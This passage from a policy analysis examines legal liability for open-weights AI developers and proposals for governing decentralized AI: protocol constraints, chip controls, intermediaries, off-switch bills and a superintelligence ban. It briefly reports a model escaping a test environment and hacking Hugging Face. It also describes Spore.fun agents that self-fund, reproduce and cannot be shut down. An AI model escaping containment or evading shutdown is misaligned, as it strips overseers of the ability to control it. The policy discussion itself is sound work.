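General-purpose models have many lawful uses, so a host does not induce copyright infringement just by listing one. The inducement test would apply if the host or a fine-tuner promoted the model for copying. For example, someone might train an add-on to imitate a film studio's characters and advertise it as a way to make unauthorized sequels. The advertisement would be the kind of evidence that defeated StreamCast. The studio might also argue that the add-on is tailored to infringement because it has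 few uses apart from drawing those characters. Tailoring is the other basis for liability that the Cox ruling left open. The fine-tuner could respond that some of the drawings are parody or another fair use.

Robinson+Cole's *Copy That* warns AI companies that tutorials, sample prompts and templates can be evidence of what a company encourages. A repository writes little of this material, but it may choose which models to feature. Civitai went further by running a market for requests, or "bounties". Researchers at Stanford and Indiana University found that most bounties asked for add-on files and that the site sold files designed to make deepfake pornography despite banning it, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*. If a site earned a commission on an infringing add-on that it could remove, it could also face vicarious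 liability, which does not require intent.

Evidence of intent has already helped one suit against a developer of open weights survive a motion to dismiss. In the artists' case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, Judge Orrick refused in August 2024 to dismiss a claim that Stability induced infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), he relied partly on comments by the company's chief executive, who had boasted that it had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. The Cox ruling probably does not defeat this claim, because it left liability for inducement in place.

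Other copyright owners are suing Stability. In April 2026, a judge let most of Getty Images' American suit go ahead, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Getty Images mostly wins surviving motion to dismiss claims* (2026). EVOX Productions sued over Stable Diffusion on July 2.

Copyright inducement does not cover a model advertised for undressing people, because the underlying wrong is not copyright infringement. A victim would need another theory, such as aiding and abetting, or a law that bans the tool itself. The advertisement would still be strong evidence of intent.

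### Should developers pay for what others do with open weights?

Stability also faces a suit over child sexual abuse images. Three Tennessee teenagers had sued Elon Musk's AI company over Grok, and in July 2026 they added Stability as a defendant, alleging that an app used to make abuse images of them relied on Stability's models. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing them, says Stability trained early versions of its models on a dataset known to contain abuse images and later removed stronger safeguards because they had made a release unpopular.

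Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) gives some support to the second allegation. Stability filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and users complained. Researchers later found that version 2 was much less popular than the versions before and after it, and that a newer model generated a higher proportion of sexual content. Stability says it has "implemented robust safeguards" and rejects the claim that safety is not a top priority.

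The case against liability starts from developers' lack of control over a model after release. Drupal founder Dries Buytaert argues in dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* that each participant should answer for what it controls: developers for training and release, product builders for what a system can do, and users for deliberate misuse. A repository would be responsible for matters such as checking files and showing where a model came from. According to Köver, the German research group AlgorithmWatch warns that holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyze research and leave the market to the few companies that already dominate it.

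In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence standard, which asks whether the developer took reasonable care, though he leaves open how far that duty should extend. He rejects strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. His example is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for that theft, and a general model can be misused in so many ways that insuring against them would be difficult. He also calls it indefensible to say that developers of base models should never be liable, a view he attributes to some in the industry.

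Negligence seems the better rule for open weights. A developer cannot monitor users after release, but it can choose the training data and test the model beforehand. These precautions matter more for an open model than for a closed one because the developer can't correct its mistakes in copies people have already downloaded. Buytaert accepts that a release is irreversible, although he thinks governments should rarely block one.

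The Stability case would be a good test because the company had already tried a safeguard. The plaintiffs may find it harder to show that keeping the safeguard would have protected them. The person who made the images might have used an older version or another company's model, and users can retrain an open model to restore what a filter removed.

### Could a government sanction or ban weights?

The Treasury could put a foreign developer on its sanctions list under IEEPA. The Fifth Circuit held in *Van Loon* that code nobody can own is not property under the act, but that ruling would not necessarily protect the developer's weights. A company can claim copyright, a familiar kind of property, in its weights and license them. But American courts have not settled whether copyright protects numbers that a computer calculates, and after an open release the developer can stop almost nobody from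 using them. If the developer were anonymous, the Treasury might be unable to show that any foreign person had an interest in the model.

IEEPA also bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings. Judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked the Trump administration's attempts to ban TikTok. A model's defenders could argue that its weights are informational materials too, but no court seems to have considered this.

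Whatever the answer, American repositories would probably remove a sanctioned developer's page at once, as GitHub did with Tornado Cash. Copies on other people's computers would keep working, because an open model needs nothing more from its developer. By contrast, the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on the Russian company Kaspersky selling antivirus software in the United States was effective partly because antivirus software needs constant updates.

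Congress could write a law specifically about weights. By July 2026 American officials had considered restricting US companies' use of Chinese open models, and more than 230 companies and organizations had signed a letter defending open weights, according to Buytaert. Buytaert would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition is hard to meet when a similar model is already available abroad.

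A ban on publishing weights would also face a free speech challenge. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician challenged rules that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program online. A Ninth Circuit panel held that source code, which programmers write and read, was protected speech and that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained it. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, but the Sixth Circuit also held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

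*Corley*, the 2001 decision about software that unlocked DVDs, is more useful to a government. The court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order forbidding a magazine to post the program or knowingly link to it, because the order targeted what the program did. The court upheld the order even though the program was already widely available elsewhere.

Weights resemble the DVD program more than an encryption researcher's source code, since people mostly run them and can learn little by reading them. Researchers do study weights to find out how models work, which strengthens publishers' argument. A narrow ban on models made to produce child sexual abuse images would have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, particularly if it exempted research. A rule requiring approval before publishing any powerful model would look more like the licensing system in *Bernstein*.

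Much might also depend on why the government considered a model dangerous. If it banned a model for being able to break into computers, it could argue that it was regulating a function. If it banned one for explaining how to make a weapon, the publisher could argue that the government was suppressing information, and a court might apply a much stricter test.

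## What rules have been proposed for systems that nobody can switch off?

A ban on publishing a model does little once thousands of people have copies, and a court order has little effect on a smart contract that nobody can change. One academic proposal would build limits into the protocols so that forbidden actions fail automatically. Other proposals would control advanced chips, enforce rules through intermediaries, require an off switch, or leave small decentralized projects alone. No AI bill in the US Congress seems to single out decentralized training, and most would bind only the largest companies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would go much further and forbid people even to possess some AI systems.

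### Two ways enforcement can fail

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong argue that every major plan for governing AI depends on having someone to direct rules at. A regulator tells a person or company what to do, checks whether they did it, and penalizes them if they didn't. Licenses and pre-release safety tests also need someone to apply for the license or submit to the test.

Rules can fail because there is nobody to apply them to, which Hu and Rong call the accountability gap. Their extreme case is an AI agent (a program that uses a model to act on its own) that anonymous developers release through smart contracts. The agent runs on a permissionless computing market and pays its bills from its own cryptocurrency wallet.

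Enforcement can also fail when a regulator finds the right person but that person can't stop the system. Hu and Rong call this the incapacitation gap. Their example is Tornado Cash, whose pools kept running after a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to prison.

Some scholars have proposed an "Algorithmic Corporation", a company that humans own and AIs run. This would give regulators someone to sue, but Hu and Rong point out that penalizing the owners would not stop agents that the owners can't control.

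Hu and Rong go too far when they conclude that either gap is enough to defeat this kind of governance. The survival of Tornado Cash doesn't show, as they say it does, that the threat of prison had no deterrent effect. Punishing one developer is mainly supposed to deter others, and the pools' survival can't show how many people decided not to build a mixer or built one that screens deposits. The sanctions also greatly reduced deposits without changing the code, so a government that can't stop a system may still be able to make it much less useful.

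### Building limits into the protocol

Hu and Rong's solution relies on a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. Some rules regulate an activity that would exist anyway, as speed limits regulate driving. Others define the activity, as the rules of chess define what counts as a move. A protocol's rules can work like those of chess, because the computers in a network ignore an invalid transaction and nobody has to catch the sender.

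Two draft standards have been proposed for AI agents on Ethereum. ERC-8004 sets up public registries of agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. An agent that doesn't register can't build a reputation, and customers who use the registries won't find it. ERC-8183 locks a customer's payment in a smart contract until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. Optional additions can block funding for a job if the agent's reputation is too low.

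Together, the standards could cut off a badly behaved agent's income. An agent running on eight H100 chips, rented at $2 per chip-hour, needs about $11,500 a month (8 × $2 × 24 × 30). If it lost its customers, it would eventually have to stop, even if nobody learned who had launched it.

Hu and Rong acknowledge that neither standard is widely used and that both govern only the agents that join. A registered wallet doesn't identify a person, and an agent with a bad reputation might be able to start again with a new wallet. An evaluator confirms that an agent finished a job but doesn't check whether the job was lawful. If a fraudster hired an agent to write scam messages and an accomplice acted as evaluator, the payment would go through. Neither standard restricts training a model or copying its weights.

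Someone would have to write better constraints, and Hu and Rong expect the power to go to chipmakers, blockchain developers and standards bodies, which often answer to the public less than regulators do. They therefore set four conditions:

- the rules need a legitimate source of authority;
- people must be able to challenge and revise them;
- the public must be able to understand what they do; and
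- nobody may use them to dominate others.

The second condition is hard to reconcile with the problem the constraints are meant to solve. If people can revise a protocol, a court can give them orders, as Judge Orrick did with the Ooki DAO's token holders, but if nobody can revise it, any harmful rule in it is permanent.

A rival network could also reject the constraints and take in the agents that other networks exclude. Hu and Rong reply that governments would need to deal with only a few identifiable builders. This is a good answer for hardware, since few companies make chips that can hide a job from the machine's owner. It is less convincing for blockchains, because anyone can copy the software and start another network. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, miners moved abroad. Ethereum's own developers are trying to make it harder to exclude transactions, which is the opposite of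 what Hu and Rong's proposal requires.

Railgun is the best evidence that a network might adopt constraints voluntarily. It took over most Ethereum mixing while screening deposits for stolen money. Thieves kept using Tornado Cash, however, so constraints may attract lawful users without affecting the people they are aimed at. If networks don't adopt constraints voluntarily, a government would have to compel the builders, which is ordinary regulation of companies and developers. Hu and Rong accept this and describe it as policy moving "upstream".

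### How many AI systems have nobody in control?

Very few systems so far are impossible to switch off, because the large joint training runs and the networks that run models all have identifiable organizations or maintainers.

Hu and Rong's strongest example is Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents run inside sealed hardware on a network called Phala. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, pays for its own computing, and creates offspring when the total value of its tokens passes a set level. Hu and Rong report five generations of agents and say that even the people who launched the first ones can't inspect them, take their money or shut them down.

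The agents still depend on people to host them and buy their tokens. Sealed hardware stops a machine's owner from reading a job, but the owner can still unplug the machine. An investigator could start with whoever designed the experiment and set the level at which agents reproduce. But Spore.fun shows that a developer can deliberately give up control of a running AI system, as the developers of Tornado Cash gave up control of its pools.

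Open weights are a much more common problem. Nobody can recall a published model, but the owner of each machine running a copy can turn it off. If a model needs a rack of expensive chips, few enough people will run it that a regulator could contact them all, but it could not realistically find everyone running a small model on a laptop.

### Controlling chips and large clusters

Developers who spread a training run across the world still need chips. Transformer's article on decentralized training explains why Heim and Pilz think governments can keep track of the largest runs. Officials could record the purchases of the few companies that buy chips on a huge scale. Cloud companies already collect data on how much computing their customers use, and could share it to stop developers from hiding a run by dividing it among several providers. Building the sites in secret would be difficult, because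 even the smaller ones would be large and would need a lot of new fiber-optic cable between them.

Some proposals go further and would register the chips themselves. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests a directory of who owns each advanced chip. The chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were training, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to check for secret large training runs.

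The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10²³, would have been legal but monitored. Many of its contributors could not have taken part from their own premises, because the expected minimum of eight B200s is equivalent to about 18 H100s:

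8 × 36,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 18

A rule this strict would therefore cover decentralized training without regulators having to identify a coordinator. Kryś and colleagues make a more modest case for controlling hardware. They argue that export controls still matter because new training methods change how developers use chips without reducing how many they need. They suggest that the controls focus more on memory speed and the equipment that connects chips within a machine.

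The approach gets weaker as the machines get smaller. Pluralis trained a model mostly on consumer GPUs, and registering every gaming PC would be expensive and intrusive. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, as Hyperdimensional argued in 2024, because cheaper computing gradually brings smaller developers above it. If governments raise the threshold, they miss small models that have become as capable as the old large ones. According to the essay, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release.

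Limiting large clusters could make decentralized networks more attractive. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Contributors to decentralized networks who already own machines would not need to build anything, so their computing power would become more valuable.

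### Working through intermediaries

A government that can't stop a system can try to cut it off from the companies that serve it. This has worked better than any other approach to ownerless software, because most of Tornado Cash's larger intermediaries eventually stopped serving it.

AI networks may be easier to isolate than a mixer. Covenant's contributors exchanged their work through Cloudflare's storage service, and most people download models from Hugging Face. Even an agent with its own wallet has to pay suppliers who accept its tokens, and those suppliers need an exchange to convert the tokens into ordinary money for their electricity bills.

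But a single willing intermediary can keep a system usable, as Titan Builder did for Tornado Cash. Lawful users also tend to leave first. And once someone has downloaded a model, they can use it without any intermediary, so this method works much better for networks that provide a continuing service than for published weights.

Requiring companies to cut off a network would also need a legal basis. American sanctions require a foreign interest in the property, which a network launched in Ohio might not have. A court could order web hosts to remove a site, as Judge Orrick did in the Ooki case, but only after someone had won a lawsuit. Congress could let an agency act faster. The risk is that cautious companies would cut off lawful projects too, since a company usually loses little by dropping a small customer.

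### Requiring an off switch

Somebody almost always controls a system when it launches, even if they give up control an hour later. A law could require that person to keep a way of stopping it. This duty would be easy to enforce for a smart contract, because anyone can read the published code and see whether it has a stop function. A regulator would not need to wait for harm or prove what the founders intended.

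The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a similar proposal, but for large companies. It would require them to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things. Ignoring such an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill applies to a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year and developed it with more than $100 million of computing power. Covenant-72B would not come close. If its contributors' B200s ran at half their peak speed and cost $6.25 an hour to rent, then:

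4.8 × 10²³ ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 4.3 × 10⁸ chip-seconds ≈ 119,000 chip-hours

119,000 × $6.25 ≈ $740,000

Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be less than a tenth of the threshold. The bill also exempts systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A company that only posts weights for download would probably not be covered either, because the definition refers to offering access through a hosted service or something similar.

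Its sponsors, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, were responding to a different problem, involving a model that an identifiable company ran. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), one reason for the bill was that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. But the bill would have the Department of Homeland Security update the definitions every year, taking into account how companies make their model weights available, so the department might be able to extend the duty to smaller networks without another vote in Congress.

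An off switch creates risks because thieves can steal the keys, as they did from a bZx developer in 2021. Requiring several keyholders to agree would make theft harder but would slow an emergency stop. A government could also misuse the switch, for example to shut down a model it disliked.

The duty would also conflict with the bills that protect cryptocurrency developers who can't control users' money, which give developers a reason to give up control. Congress could reconcile the two by distinguishing the power to pause a system from the power to take money out of it.

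A duty to keep an off switch is hardest to apply to published weights, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Applying the duty to weights would therefore amount to banning open models. It would make more sense to limit it to networks that run models or handle payments, and to deal with the release of dangerous weights separately. Even then, anonymous founders could ignore the law, and a government would have to fall back on controls on chips or intermediaries.

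### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in early September 2026 and published it on September 23. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

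The ban would also cover systems with any one of six "precursor" characteristics. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it.

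For decentralized networks, the list of forbidden acts matters most in Bernie Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor characteristic. It also reports that criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

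A prosecutor would therefore not have to identify the coordinator of a training run. In a run like Covenant's, every contributor holds a complete copy of the model and might be guilty of possessing it, as might someone who downloaded the finished weights. Investors, and perhaps token holders who voted to pay for the run, might be guilty of funding it. Contributors to a Pluralis run would have a better defense because each holds only part of the model, though a court could still decide that they had helped develop it.

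The bill would close the accountability gap by making almost everyone involved responsible. The record industry tried something similar by suing individual users, and people kept sharing music. Prison is a stronger deterrent than a settlement of a few thousand dollars, but prosecutors would find it harder to justify against someone who lent a spare machine. The bill would do little about copies held abroad, although it would require the new department to seek international agreements.

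The bill's breadth is also the main objection to it. Reason notes that the sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, so the bill would ban AI already in use. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes a permanent ban by one country alone, though he has long called for a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause. He is right that the definitions matter as much as the goal. If "deceive humans" covered any chatbot that can write a convincing lie, the ban could reach even a model as weak as Covenant-72B.

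Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass in the current Congress, despite support from some employees of leading AI companies. It will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes by then. Casar has said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI should be a priority for the next Congress.

Another draft bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would instead bind only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and would stop states from regulating how AI systems are built, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. It could therefore cancel the reporting duties that California places on smaller developers, including a startup that coordinates a very large decentralized training run.

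### Leaving small projects alone

Governments could also decide that decentralized training doesn't yet need special rules. Covenant-72B is far behind the frontier, and anyone can download better open models, so it adds almost nothing to what a criminal can do. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do. They say intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and society can develop good enough defenses.

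They also see benefits that a rule might destroy. Cheap models with many owners could keep a few companies or countries from controlling a technology that everyone depends on. Decentralized methods could also train on private data, such as car sensor readings, without the data's owners handing it over.

Hyperdimensional argues more broadly for restraint, warning that attempts to control AI could resemble the war on drugs and drive development out of sight. Officials can watch Covenant's work today because the company publishes it. If small training runs became illegal, the people who continued would have good reason to stop publishing.

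The case is strong for training but much weaker for networks that run models, because those networks can use the best open models and their users are not limited to what decentralized training can produce. The claim about dispersing power also needs checking network by network. Bittensor, for example, has thousands of participants, but its three keyholders have more control over it than all the others combined.

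Even if decentralized models stay three years behind the frontier, they will eventually be able to do whatever worries governments about today's best models. Kryś and colleagues also warn that decentralized training could matter much more if the companies that now publish their model weights stopped doing so.

Governments could leave small training runs alone and decide in advance what would make them intervene. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations already works roughly this way. A run would need about 21 times Covenant-72B's computation to reach it. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured in 2025, that increase would have taken about a year. Growth has since slowed, so legislators probably have longer, but a single well-funded project could reach the threshold much sooner.
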